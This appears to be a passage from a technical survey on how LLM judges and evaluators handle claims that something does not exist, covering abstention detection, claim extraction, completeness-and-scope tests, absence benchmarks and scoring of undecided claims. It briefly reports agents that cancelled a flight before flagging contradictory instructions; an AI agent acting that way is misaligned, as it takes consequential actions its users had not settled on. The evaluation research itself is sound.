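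When a reply corrects the question, a judge can mistake a false claim of absence for an abstention. The AbstentionBench judge prompt gives the example "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" and counts "Leopards don't have wings", a true claim of absence, as an abstention. If a model answered the Harlow Bridge question with "Nobody inspected that bridge before 2015", the same rule could class that false reply as an abstention too, because accuracy doesn't affect the label. Kirichenko and colleagues can accept this because their datasets already record which questions have false premises. An evaluator without such labels has to treat every correction as a claim and check it.

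The response "I found nothing, so there is none" contains two claims that need separate verdicts. "I found nothing" reports on the sources, and "there is none" is a claim of absence inferred from that report. A judge that gives the whole sentence one verdict may check only the part it can verify.

### Sentences that claim extraction throws away

A sorting rule can't classify a sentence that an earlier step has removed. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a tool that extracts checkable claims from long answers. In its first stage, a model checks whether each sentence contains anything verifiable, and the tool drops those that don't.

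Under the prompt for this stage, a sentence "about a lack of information" contains no "specific and verifiable proposition". The prompt's example is a sentence saying that a dataset does not contain information about X. To test such tools, Metropolitansky and Larson also had people label 6,490 sentences under a narrower rule, which excluded sentences about the model's inability to answer, such as "The search results did not find any indication of X".

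This exclusion is right for a statement that the search results don't mention X. A typical fact-checker searches the web, and whether it finds a page that mentions X doesn't show whether those particular results did. Someone could still check the statement by reading the results, but the tool feeds into a different kind of check.

"There is no information about any failed inspection" is also about a lack of information, but it may be a claim about the world. The prompt's wording doesn't stop the tool from dropping it, and none of the prompt's worked examples is a claim of absence. Suppose a response says that the bridge opened in 2010, that inspectors examined it once a year, and that there is no record of any failure. If the tool drops the third statement and the evidence supports the other two, precision is a perfect 2/2, even though the dropped statement was the only one that answered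 the question.

A later stage of Claimify could help, because it sets a sentence aside unless a group of readers would probably agree on what it means. "No information is available" looks like an obvious candidate for this test, but the first stage has probably dropped it already. An evaluator could run the test first. If readers would agree that the sentence describes the supplied material, the evaluator should check it against that material. If they would disagree, it is safer to treat the sentence as a claim of absence and decide how much evidence it needs. This will sometimes mark down a response that was only describing its sources, but letting a false claim through unchecked seems worse.

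Claim-extraction tools vary widely in how often they drop non-answers. On the same answers from Microsoft Copilot, VeriScore found at least one claim in 40.4% of sentences, Claimify in 58.3%, and SAFE in 98.7%. SAFE has no instructions for sentences without claims, so it will probably turn many non-answers into claims and send them on for checking. Two evaluations that use the same judge and the same evidence can therefore differ on "no information is available", with one dropping it and the other checking it as a claim.

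### Scoring each part of a question

*When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a November 2026 pilot study by independent researcher Vahid Mohammadi, is the most direct test of part-by-part sorting. Each test case gives a model reference material and a three-part question, and the material often covers only some of the parts. For example, a user asks whether they must pay the UK's health surcharge for migrants, whether healthcare is then free, and whether it covers their family.

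Mohammadi wrote five such questions, on immigration, international education and software tools, and paired each with six packages of material. Three packages covered one part of the question, two covered two parts, and one covered all three. This gave 30 cases with 50 covered and 40 uncovered parts. He also tried to include material that invites unsupported conclusions. For example, one healthcare package says that the surcharge is compulsory and that family members have the same entitlement as the main visa holder, but it doesn't say what the payment buys, so it doesn't support the tempting conclusion "So healthcare is free for all of you".

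A judge gives each part one of six verdicts:

- Correct answer: the material covers the part, and the reply uses only the material.
- Answer plus claim: the reply answers a covered part but adds something unsupported.
- Unnecessary withholding: the material covers the part, but the reply doesn't answer it.
- Correct withholding: the material doesn't cover the part, and the reply makes no claim about it.
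- Unsupported claim: the material doesn't cover the part, but the reply makes a claim anyway.
- Refusal: the reply declines on safety or policy grounds.

An added claim counts against the reply even if it is true. Advice counts as a claim only if it states a fact. A faithful paraphrase is fine, but one that strengthens the material, for example by turning "most" into "all", counts as an added claim. Under these definitions, a claim of absence about a part the material doesn't cover is unsupported, as a sound evaluation requires. However, the scheme gives the same verdict to "I don't know", "the material doesn't cover this" and complete silence, which are all acceptable ways of withholding an answer.

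The study tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with five samples per case. Each model gave 150 responses, containing 450 parts in total, under each of two prompts. The default prompt supplied the reference material. The second prompt added a sentence telling the model to answer only from the material and to say so when the material didn't cover a part. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the first judge, and Mohammadi later rescored all the responses with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each cell below gives the rate under the first judge, then under the second.

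| Model and prompt | Unsupported claims on uncovered parts | Claims added to covered parts | Parts handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, default | 0.71 / 0.85 | 0.25 / 0.56 | 0.54 / 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, default | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.26 / 0.41 | 0.44 / 0.32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, added sentence | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.02 / 0.17 | 0.99 / 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, added sentence | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.87 / 0.81 |

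Under the first judge, the added sentence cut the rate of unsupported claims on uncovered parts from 0.71 to 0.00 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.90 to 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B. The second judge found nearly the same drop, so the result doesn't depend on which judge did the scoring. The high default rates mostly reflect what the models do when nobody tells them how to use the material. The added sentence had a small drawback for Llama, which then withheld an answer on 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

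Most of the remaining errors were answers that overstated the material. For instance, the material said that many job sites prohibit bots, but a model answered with a flat "No". Giving each response a single label would hide this kind of error, since the response as a whole is mostly right.

The comparison between the two models was much less stable. Under the first judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 handled more parts correctly than Llama with the default prompt, by 0.10 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.19). Under the second judge the difference was −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.08), which no longer distinguishes the two models. The second judge found many more added claims in both models' answers, but the increase was larger for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 0.25 to 0.56. The first judge may have favoured its own answers or just been lenient towards the way that model writes, and the data can't separate these explanations.

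Mohammadi also scored 20 hand-labelled responses from earlier runs with RAGAS faithfulness, to see whether a standard metric could do the same job. He had judged five of them free of unsupported claims. RAGAS scored all 20 below 1, and no cut-off separated those five from the rest. Its verdicts matched his on 15 responses, no more than if it had rejected everything, while the study's own judge matched his on 19. RAGAS marked responses down for saying that information was missing, as well as for giving advice and doing arithmetic on supplied figures. A metric that penalises honest non-answers fails to sort responses, as does one that gives every non-answer full marks.

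The hand checks suggest that the judge's verdicts are more trustworthy on whether a reply answered a part at all, which was easy for both person and judge to decide, than on whether it slightly overstated the material, which was hard for both. Mohammadi labelled three samples of 30 parts without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the first round, before he added the "answer plus claim" verdict, he and the judge agreed on 28 of 30. After he added it, agreement fell to 18 of 30, and five of the twelve disagreements were his own mistakes. With clearer rules, agreement in the third round was 20 of 30 with the first judge and 22 with the second.

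This is a small study. One person wrote the cases, the rules and all the hand labels, which cover only 90 parts across three versions of the rules. He tested two models, one of which was also the first judge, and both judges come from the same company. The effect of the added sentence is so large that it probably holds despite these weaknesses, at least for questions like these. The rates of added claims are much less reliable, since they more than doubled in three of the four rows when the judge changed.

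### How well judges recognise an abstention

The easiest way to find abstentions is to search for phrases such as "I don't know". Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found the keyword rules used in earlier work unreliable, though they give no error figures. For example, a search for "I don't know" would flag "I don't know of any failure except the one in 2012", which answers the question. It would miss "You would have to ask the bridge's owner", which is an abstention without any of the usual words. "No record" can appear in either a report on the sources or a claim of absence, so a keyword search can't distinguish the two.

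Prompted judges do better. MTRAG's detector checks for plain "I don't know" responses, which are among the easier ones to classify. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three judges on broader definitions of abstention. They labelled 300 responses by hand as full abstentions, partial abstentions or neither, then used half to develop the judge and half to test it.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
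|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Precision is the share of responses labelled as abstentions that really were abstentions, and recall is the share of real abstentions that the judge found. The three accuracies are practically the same, since one point on about 150 responses is one or two responses, but the errors differ. GPT-4o was nearly always right when it labelled a response an abstention, but it missed almost a quarter of the real ones. Kirichenko and colleagues chose the smallest judge, which was cheapest and had the best recall. Their prompt also told the judge whether the model was supposed to abstain, with a warning that this label might be wrong. Someone grading ordinary user questions has no such label and may get worse results from the same judge.

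Xie and colleagues had a person check 100 verdicts by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, all on questions without an answer. The person disagreed with 16. In 10 of those, the judge labelled the response an abstention and the person did not. Abstaining was the right response to every question, so each of these 10 errors counted a wrong response as correct. If the other six disagreements went the opposite way, the judge overstated the abstention rate by four percentage points.

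Xie and colleagues regard this bias as acceptable because it doesn't systematically favour any model. But all 100 responses they checked came from one model, which was also the judge, so their check can't establish that. Three judges agreed with one another on 92.3% of abstention verdicts, more often than the default judge agreed with the person (84%), but judges given the same prompt may well share the mistakes it causes. The study's main finding is that access to search lowered the average abstention accuracy of nine models from 54.7% to 47.7%. Judge errors would cancel out in that comparison if they were equally common with and without search, but nobody has checked this.

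The most accurate judge so far comes from a test of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one where it should stop or ask. Three people labelled 200 of the responses. The judge, GPT-5.4, differed from their majority on 4, each time labelling a response as an abstention when the majority had not. It correctly labelled all of the roughly 64 abstentions (about 32% of the responses), so about 4 of its 68 or so abstention labels were wrong. In a second round with new labellers and 80 new responses, it missed one abstention and wrongly labelled one other response as an abstention.

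To reach this accuracy, Liu and colleagues revised the rules over three major rounds of checking, wrote separate guidance for eight kinds of situation, and told the judge which kind applied and what the agent should do. Adding other judges didn't help. On the labelled responses from both rounds, GPT-5.4 alone matched the human labels 97.1% of the time, compared with 94.6% for a majority vote of three judges.

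Whether a judge reports too many abstentions or too few seems to depend on the judge and the wording of its rules, so a designer can't assume that judges always report too many and correct for it. The checks by Xie and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues suggest that judges report too many. But all three judges in AbstentionBench missed more abstentions than they wrongly reported, and GPT-4o missed about seven for each one it wrongly reported.

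The definition of abstention can change scores more than the judge does. In AgentAbstain, an agent that stops without saying anything fails the task, but silence about an uncovered part was acceptable in Mohammadi's study. When Liu and colleagues recalculated their results with silent stops counted as passes, one model's score (Kimi K2.5) rose from 33.5% to 57.6%. They kept the stricter rule because a silent stop gives the user nothing to act on.

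A judge that sees only the agent's final message can also mislabel a run, even if it reads the message correctly. In 115 runs, 2.6% of those where the agent should have stopped, the judge labelled the final message an abstention, but the agent had already gone ahead with the task. Some agents, for example, cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Liu and colleagues caught 98 of the 115 by comparing the message with a log of the agent's actions. The other 17 were requests for information, where the message was the only output. A claim such as "I searched the records and found nothing" needs the same comparison, because a judge that reads only the claim can't tell whether the model searched.

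## Deciding whether a claim that nothing exists is justified

An evaluator can confirm from a log that a model searched the records and found nothing, but not that there was nothing to find. To judge a claim that no failure is on record anywhere, the evaluator also has to know what the search covered and compare that with what the user asked.

### The completeness and scope test

*When Absence Is Evidence* proposes that finding no mention of something justifies answering "there is none" only when the evidence is complete and covers the whole scope of the question. Min and colleagues (a different team from the one behind FActScore) illustrate this rule with an invented conference, MLConf 2024. The question is whether any paper, in any track, had a title containing "calibrated retrieval". In each version of the example, a model sees the same list of titles, none of which contains the phrase,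 but the list comes from a different source.

| Source of the titles | Scope | Complete for that scope? | Justified answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search | All tracks | No | Unknown |
| Official index of the whole conference | All tracks | Yes | There is none |
| Official index of the main track | Main track | Yes | Unknown |

The main-track index is official and complete, but a matching paper could have appeared in another track.

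This rule applies only after someone has looked for evidence supporting the fact in question and found none. The right answer is then "there is none" if the evidence establishes that it is complete for its scope, and if that scope covers the whole question. Otherwise, the right answer is "unknown". If one of the Harlow reports records a failure, that report refutes "it never failed", whether or not the reports are complete.

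Because the rule compares two scopes, a file can be complete for one question and incomplete for another. Even the partial Harlow file, with reports for 2010, 2011 and 2013, is enough to justify "it didn't fail in 2010 or 2011". The word "anywhere" also widens a claim's scope. If the owner recorded results elsewhere too, even all five reports would justify only "no failure is on record in these reports".

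Over-closure means concluding "there is none" from evidence that doesn't settle the matter, and under-closure means answering "unknown" when complete evidence does settle it. An evaluator has to measure both errors, because a model can avoid over-closure by always answering "unknown", or under-closure by always answering "there is none".

### How well language models apply the test

Min and colleagues built a benchmark called CROWN-QA to measure the two errors. Its main part has 2,500 matched pairs of examples about student records, grant eligibility, medical contraindications, legal rules and catalogues. The two examples in a pair have the same question and the same facts, but the evidence fully covers the question in only one of them. In the other, it is either partial or complete for the wrong scope. In one pair, the question is whether MLConf 2025 published a paper with "structured prompt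 plans" in its title, and the evidence lists three titles without the phrase. The titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings in one example and from the "highlights digest" in the other. Nothing else changes, so a model can get both right only by taking into account what the source covers.

The study tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, and Anthropic's smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The plain prompt asked whether the absence justified a negative answer, without explaining the rule. Over-closure ranged from 37% to 76% and under-closure from 1% to 22%, so all three models tended to answer "there is none". Gemma had the lowest under-closure rate mainly because it gave that answer to nearly everything.

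| Prompt (over-closure % / under-closure %) | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37 / 22 | 41 / 12 | 76 / 1 |
| States the rule | 27 / 13 | 13 / 20 | 45 / 5 |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28 / 4 | 12 / 8 | 25 / 5 |
| Rule, with "unknown" as the default if uncertain | 13 / 31 | 12 / 22 | 31 / 7 |
| Rule, with a second pass to check the answer | 9 / 42 | 17 / 13 | 52 / 2 |
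| Model writes out both scopes | 20 / 14 | 13 / 11 | 56 / 2 |
| Model writes out both scopes, with reasoning | 25 / 4 | 18 / 7 | 40 / 2 |

Min and colleagues conclude that prompting mostly trades over-closure for under-closure, or the reverse. For example, the "unknown" default lowered over-closure but raised under-closure in every model, compared with the rule alone. Their conclusion seems slightly too pessimistic about combining the rule with reasoning, which reduced both errors for Qwen and Haiku compared with the plain prompt.

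The models barely improved on cases where the text only implies that the evidence is partial. Some of the benchmark's examples state the evidence's coverage outright ("this is the complete list"), some paraphrase such a statement, and some only imply the coverage through the name of the source, as with the highlights digest. Others mention a complete source that isn't the one shown. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models got both members of a complete-and-partial pair right 95% to 100% of the time when the text stated its coverage outright, but only 6% to 15% when the source's name implied it.

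Almost all the failures in the implied group were over-closure. Under the four main prompts, the models recognised implicitly complete evidence 82% to 100% of the time, but answered "unknown" for implicitly partial evidence only 0% to 28% of the time. The highest that rate reached under any of the seven prompts was 58%, from Qwen with a second pass. With that prompt, Qwen recognised only 54% of the complete sources, and its scores imply that it gave both sources in a pair the same answer about 83% of the time. It had become more reluctant to say "there is none", but not much better at telling complete sources from partial ones.

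The labels in this group follow from how the researchers built the examples, not from human readers' judgement. The partial sources were an "activity feed", an "update bulletin", a "highlights digest" and a "briefing summary". Few people would expect a highlights digest to list everything, but an activity feed arguably might. But the models did badly on all four, so one doubtful phrase can't explain the result.

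A smaller part of the benchmark uses real drug labels from the US government site DailyMed and real conference proceedings from the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers. One question asks whether Section 5 of the atropine label contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model sees the whole section, a single subsection, or the label's Highlights page, which carries a notice that it doesn't include everything. When the prompt stated the rule and asked for reasoning, the three models correctly answered "unknown" for 85% to 100% of the Highlights pages. The equivalent for the proceedings was a selection of titles from two collections, with no such notice, and Qwen answered "unknown" 67% of the time, Haiku 28% and Gemma 3%. Results on the proceedings were also unstable. When the prompt stated the rule but didn't ask for reasoning, Qwen answered "unknown" to every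 question, including those it could have answered from a full index, while Gemma answered "there is none" to almost all of them.

These results suggest that whoever assembles the evidence could take the easy precaution of writing down what it covers and whether it is complete, so that the judge doesn't have to infer this from a title. Errors on the prompts that had models write out both scopes also support this. In 45% to 72% of the wrong answers that models gave to these prompts without extra reasoning, the first mistake was in describing what the evidence covered.

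The three models were answering questions, not grading responses, so applying the results to judges is an inference. The inference is fairly small, because the prompt told the models that the fact was absent and asked only whether this justified a negative answer, and a judge must decide the same thing about a claim of absence. Judges could make worse errors, because they must also establish that the fact is absent and they read a confident claim before deciding. But all three models were small, and a frontier model might do much better.

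### Noticing what is missing

A judge may also have to notice for itself that something is missing, for example when the cover sheet lists five inspections but the file has no report for 2012 or 2014. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a very simple form of this skill. Models received an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and had to list what was missing. The 4,302 items were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code.

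The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71.2% on F1, which penalises both missed omissions and falsely reported ones. No model exceeded 40% on code. Three of the models did far better when asked to find lines that the researchers had inserted, scoring around 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores on the original task by 35.7% on average. Fu and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism, which lets a model relate one part of a text to another, has nothing to attend to where text is missing. The placeholder result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

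Part of AbsenceBench now looks close to solved. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026) reran it with Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, which scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences. It scored only 23% or 45% on code, depending on the prompt, because it found at least 93% of the missing lines but also listed many that weren't missing. An initial run had scored only 59% to 71% overall, and the high scores came after Benjelloun and colleagues split the work into smaller batches and checked the format of each output. In June 2026 the benchmark's own leaderboard, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still had Gemini 2.5 Flash in first place, so it doesn't show how the models of late 2026 perform.

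AbsenceBench gives the model an intact original for comparison, which an evaluator rarely has. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges in a harder and more realistic setting, where they compared medical notes with transcripts of the consultations. Eight judge designs scored a note with an added or altered fact below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time. When the note left out a fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. Asking about completeness, taking several votes and rewording the prompt didn't make the judges usable.

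Breaking the task into smaller checks helped, but the detection rate was still low. When the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, the more sensitive version flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the correct ones. The eight original designs ran without any reasoning, which probably hurt them, and the lead author works for Composo, an evaluation company. But the same asymmetry appears in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), where three older Qwen models reviewed answer keys and caught 71% to 86% of planted wrong entries but only 10% to 38% of planted omissions. The model that caught the most omissions also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for each correct key.

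An omission from a note isn't the same as a claim of absence, but an evaluator can handle both the same way, by asking about specific items. A judge asked "Is this file complete?" has nothing specific to look for. The evaluator can instead ask whether the file contains a report for 2010, for 2011, and so on for each of the five years. A simple program may be able to answer those questions without a judge.

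### When nobody can show that a search was complete

A search of the open web never comes with a cover sheet, so the completeness test almost always returns "unknown". An empty search still tells the evaluator something, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a record exists, and let d be the probability that the search would find it if it does. Assume that the search never reports a record that doesn't exist. A search can then come back empty either because there is no record, with probability 1 − p, or because there is one and the search missed it, with probability p(1 − d). The probability that no record exists, given an empty search, is

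(1 − p) / [(1 − p) + p(1 − d)].

When p = 0.5, this simplifies to 1/(2 − d).

| Probability that a record exists, before searching | After an empty search with d = 0.9 | After an empty search with d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 that none exists | 0.59 that none exists |
| 0.8 | 0.71 that none exists | 0.26 that none exists |

If the prior probability that a record exists is 0.8, there is still a 29% chance that it exists after the good search finds nothing. After the poor search finds nothing, the probability that there is no record stays close to its initial value of 0.2. To be 95% sure that there is no record, an evaluator needs d to be about 0.95 when the prior is 0.5, and about 0.99 when it is 0.8.

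Repeating a search helps only to the extent that the attempts fail independently. Three independent searches with d = 0.3 would all miss an existing record 34% of the time (0.7³), which raises the probability that no record exists from 0.59 to 0.74. Three rewordings of one query on the same search engine raise it much less, because they mostly miss the same records. If only 40% of inspection records are online, more web searching can't raise d above 0.4, and with a prior of 0.5 the probability that no record exists can't go above 0.63.

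Claims about events need a further step, because something can happen without leaving a record. Suppose inspectors write down 90% of failures, owners put half of those records online, and the search finds 80% of what is online. The chance that the search would reveal a given failure is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, even though the search finds most of what is online.

An evaluator can estimate d by running the same search for things it knows to exist. If the search finds the failure records for 18 of 30 bridges known to have failed, d is roughly 0.6. This is probably an overestimate, because known failures tend to be the well-publicised ones.

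An empty search makes absence more likely whenever d is above zero, so the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is too strong. Saeed and Razniewski still made the saying a hard rule in their judge's prompt, which is a sensible default when the judge sees only a few search results and d is probably low.

Models may read too much into a failed search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes an experiment that removed every document supporting the correct answer from search agents' results. Every model then did worse than when it answered from memory without searching. Some may have picked up wrong answers from the remaining pages, but a model that treated the failed search as weak evidence should have kept more of the answers it already had right.

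### When silence counts against a claim

Human fact-checkers rarely know d, but they make the same judgement informally. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, which annotators relabelled using evidence from the web. Many of those organisations call a claim false when they find nothing to support it. The AVeriTeC guidelines generally reserve "refuted" for claims that the evidence contradicts, but they also allow it when a claim is extremely unlikely given what the sources do and don't contain. An annotator who is still in doubt should choose "not enough evidence".

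In the worked examples, the label depends on whether evidence would have appeared if it existed. One example is the claim that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was the country's first nationwide curfew since independence, which implies that there were no earlier ones in that period. A search finds no earlier curfew, but documents about one might never have reached the internet, so the label is "not enough evidence". Annotators may mark "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted, because so much has been written about her that a Canadian connection would almost certainly have come up. The same claim is labelled "not enough info" in FEVER, where the label was based on selected sentences from Wikipedia rather than on everything a web search could find.

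Another claim was that the Indian government had announced an internet shutdown to prevent panic about the coronavirus. If the annotator could find the government's other announcements but not this one, the claim would be refuted, because finding the others would show that the search worked. But the official channels didn't publish in English, so an English search could easily have missed such an announcement, and the right label was "not enough evidence".

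An annotator can sometimes turn an open search into a nearly closed one by finding where the evidence would appear if it existed. To check a claim that the Reserve Bank of India had banned one banknote and introduced another, the annotator first asked where the bank announces changes to the currency. The bank posts all official communication on its website, so the annotator could search there and treat the absence of an announcement as strong evidence against the claim. Similarly, before marking a quotation as refuted, annotators should show that they can find other statements by the same person, preferably on the same topic, but not the quotation or a paraphrase of it.

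An evaluator could copy this method by requiring evidence that a search can find the kind of thing the claim says doesn't exist. The guidelines still leave the decision to the annotator's judgement, and it isn't clear how consistently people make it. When a second group relabelled 100 claims, agreement was substantial (κ = 0.619, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that figure covers all the verdicts and doesn't separately measure agreement on choosing between "refuted" and "not enough evidence".

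AI systems that do research need the same discipline, because they have to state what earlier work did not do. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, audited claims by four such systems. AI-Scientist-v2 wrote that earlier methods for solving certain equations with neural networks had never separately tested a particular design choice. The auditors had the abstracts of four related papers, which neither confirmed nor refuted this. Both the automated audit and a human reviewer left the claim as unverifiable, because a paper can include a test that its abstract doesn't mention.

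The claim fails the completeness test because an abstract isn't a complete account of a paper's experiments. It probably also fails the scope test, since four papers are unlikely to be all the earlier work on such methods. Reading the full papers and their appendices would fix only the first problem.

In the same audit, another system, InternAgent-1.5, wrote that it couldn't yet separate the effect of one component from random variation. The reviewers checked the inventory of runs, confirmed that the matching runs without that component were missing from the recorded comparison, and marked the claim as supported. The evidence was adequate because the inventory listed the runs and the claim covered only the recorded comparison.

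### What to require before accepting "there is none"

A claim of absence should come with a record of the search behind it. Suppose the user had supplied no file, and the model had gone online and concluded that the Harlow Bridge never failed an inspection before 2015. A usable record might look like this:

| What to record | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Scope of the claim | Every inspection from 2010 to 2014 |
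| Places searched, and what each covers | Owner's online archive (complete for 2012 to 2014); local newspaper archive (selected articles) |
| Exact queries | "Harlow Bridge inspection"; "Harlow Bridge failed" |
| Date of the search | 3 March 2026 |
| Outcome of each search | Owner's archive: no failure listed; newspaper archive: timed out |

The record shows that no search has covered 2010 or 2011 and that one of the two searches never ran, so the evaluator should rate the claim "insufficient". The record would support a narrower statement, "the owner's online archive lists no failure for 2012 to 2014".

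The outcome column matters because software can easily report a failed search as an empty one. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying what business agents may do, gives each required piece of evidence one of four labels: found, searched for but not found, lookup failed, or out of date. It forbids replacing a failed or empty lookup with a default such as "zero" or "false". Whether an empty result counts as a real negative depends on what the source covers.

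Search tools can also omit from their output part of what they searched. The verifier in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) checks logs of what agents did, and its log searches show only 20 matches by default. To establish that an agent never used a named tool, the verifier checks every recorded tool call. It doesn't accept an exploratory search with no matches, or a shortened view of the log, as proof about the parts it hasn't examined. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) describes a stricter procedure that requires a separate negative review of every page before certifying that something is absent. It also warns that reading the whole log can't reveal events the log didn't record.

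An evaluator can score the search as well as the answer. *GroundEval* (2026) includes questions such as whether anyone wrote a review after a particular incident. The test's designers know where an agent ought to look, and a correct "no" isn't enough if the agent didn't look there. This catches an agent that guesses right after one empty search. The method works because the designers control the simulated records, so evaluators working on the open web would have to list the expected places themselves.

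Finally, someone other than the model should try to prove the claim wrong. This second search should start from the user's question, look for a failure rather than for confirmation that there was none, and use sources the model didn't use. One reliable record of a failure refutes the claim. If the second search also finds nothing, confidence in the claim rises, and it rises more if the search was good and independent. With a prior of 0.5, a first search with d = 0.3 that finds nothing raises the probability that no record exists to 0.59, and an independent second search with d = 0.6 raises it to 0.78. A flat statement that no failure is on record would still have about a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

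## Scoring claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes

Some claims stay unresolved however carefully an evaluator searches. The evaluator can count these "insufficient" claims as false, count them as true (DeepEval's default), leave them out, give them partial credit, or report their share separately. There are often so many of them that this choice can change a score more than replacing the model would.

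Early tools had only two labels, so they counted undecided claims as false without drawing attention to the choice. This was probably tolerable for FActScore, which scored biographies of people with their own Wikipedia pages. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) searched Google instead of Wikipedia and was meant for a wider range of topics, but kept the two labels.

Texts on a wider range of topics contain more claims that no search can verify. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction steps on varied texts, the steps produced claims such as "My grandpa assembled a TV", which a judge with only two labels has to mark as unsupported. A later step in SAFE discards irrelevant claims, but they found that it also discarded some that a search could have checked.

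The VeriScore tool extracts only verifiable claims, yet annotators still marked 135 of its 320 test claims (42%) inconclusive. They did so in 128 of those cases because the search results didn't address some part of the claim. VeriScore counts inconclusive claims as false, which gives a score of 55% (176 of 320). Leaving them out gives 95% (176 of 185).

### One set of articles, several scores

Let s, r and u be the shares of claims that are supported, refuted and insufficient, so that s + r + u = 1. Any treatment that produces a single score can be written as

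score = s + qu,

where q is the credit for an insufficient claim. It is also the fraction of those claims that the evaluator is in effect assuming to be true. Counting them as false sets q = 0, and counting them as true sets q = 1. Leaving them out gives s/(s + r), which is the same as setting q = s/(s + r), so it assumes that undecided claims are true exactly as often as decided ones.

For LLMpedia, Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5 mini write an encyclopedia article on the engineer Vannevar Bush, then articles on the subjects it had linked to, and so on until there were about a million. Their audit took a random sample of 1,000 articles, and Wikipedia covered the subjects of 567 of them. A judge checked up to ten claims from each of GPT-5 mini's articles on those 567 subjects. As mentioned earlier, it found 68.4% of the claims supported and 1.2% refuted, with insufficient evidence for 30.5%.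 The audit also sampled articles by how many links they were from the starting article.

| Treatment of insufficient claims | Random sample | Two links away | Six links away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as false (q = 0) | 68.4% | 84.6% | 56.0% |
| Give a quarter of the credit (q = 0.25) | 76.0% | 88.2% | 66.8% |
| Leave out | 98.3% | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| Count as true (q = 1) | 98.8% | 98.9% | 99.0% |

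The articles seem to get much worse as their subjects become more obscure if we go by the first row, but very slightly better if we go by the last.

The "leave out" row is an illustration, because it treats the published shares as if all the claims were pooled. Saeed and Razniewski calculate precision for each article and then average the articles, which gives 97.1% for the random sample. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose one article has ten supported claims and another has one supported, one refuted and eight insufficient. Pooled precision is 11/12, or 92%, but the average of the two articles is (100% + 50%)/2 = 75%, because the two decided claims in the second article count as much as the ten in the first.

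Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model doesn't make more false claims about obscure subjects, and that the evidence doesn't cover what it has learned. The low share of refuted claims is consistent with this, but it would also be low if the model made up minor details about obscure subjects, since Wikipedia would rarely contradict them. If the judge's verdicts are right, between 68.4% and 98.8% of the claims in the random sample are true, and the verdicts alone can't narrow that range.

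Someone could narrow the range by estimating q directly. If a person thoroughly researched 100 of the insufficient claims and found that 60 were true, the estimate for the whole sample would be 68.4% + 0.6 × 30.5%, or about 87%. Some claims would still be unresolved, but the range would be much smaller.

The share of claims rated insufficient also depends on which sources the evaluator checks. Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5 mini write articles for 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited titles, then checked the claims against Wikipedia and again against a curated set of other websites. Wikipedia supported 86.0% of claims and was insufficient for 13.3%, while the other websites supported 76.3% and were insufficient for 23.0%. The refuted share stayed below 1% both times. The articles' lead over Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, was 6.9 points when checked against Wikipedia and 2.9 points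 when checked against the other websites.

The safest practice is to publish all three shares and name the evidence used. If a leaderboard needs a single number, the supported share is the easiest to defend, as long as it is labeled "supported by Wikipedia" and not "accurate".

### When a source doesn't mention the claim

The 1.2% refuted share partly reflects the judge's rule that a claim is refuted only if the evidence contradicts it, not if the evidence fails to mention it. In the prompt's example, the claim is that a school dates from 1920. Evidence that it dates from 1850 refutes the claim, but evidence that covers only the school's location and art courses is insufficient. A program also searches the judge's explanation of each "refuted" verdict for phrases such as "does not mention" and changes the verdict to "insufficient" if it finds one. This changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts.

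Without this rule, a judge could easily report gaps in Wikipedia as falsehoods. But under it, an invented fact often counts as insufficient even when a good source would surely have mentioned it if it were true. The FActScore annotators rejected Julia Faye's supposed role in *Cleopatra*, but LLMpedia's judge would have to leave that claim undecided. A low refuted share under this rule therefore shows only that few claims contradict an explicit statement, not that few are false.

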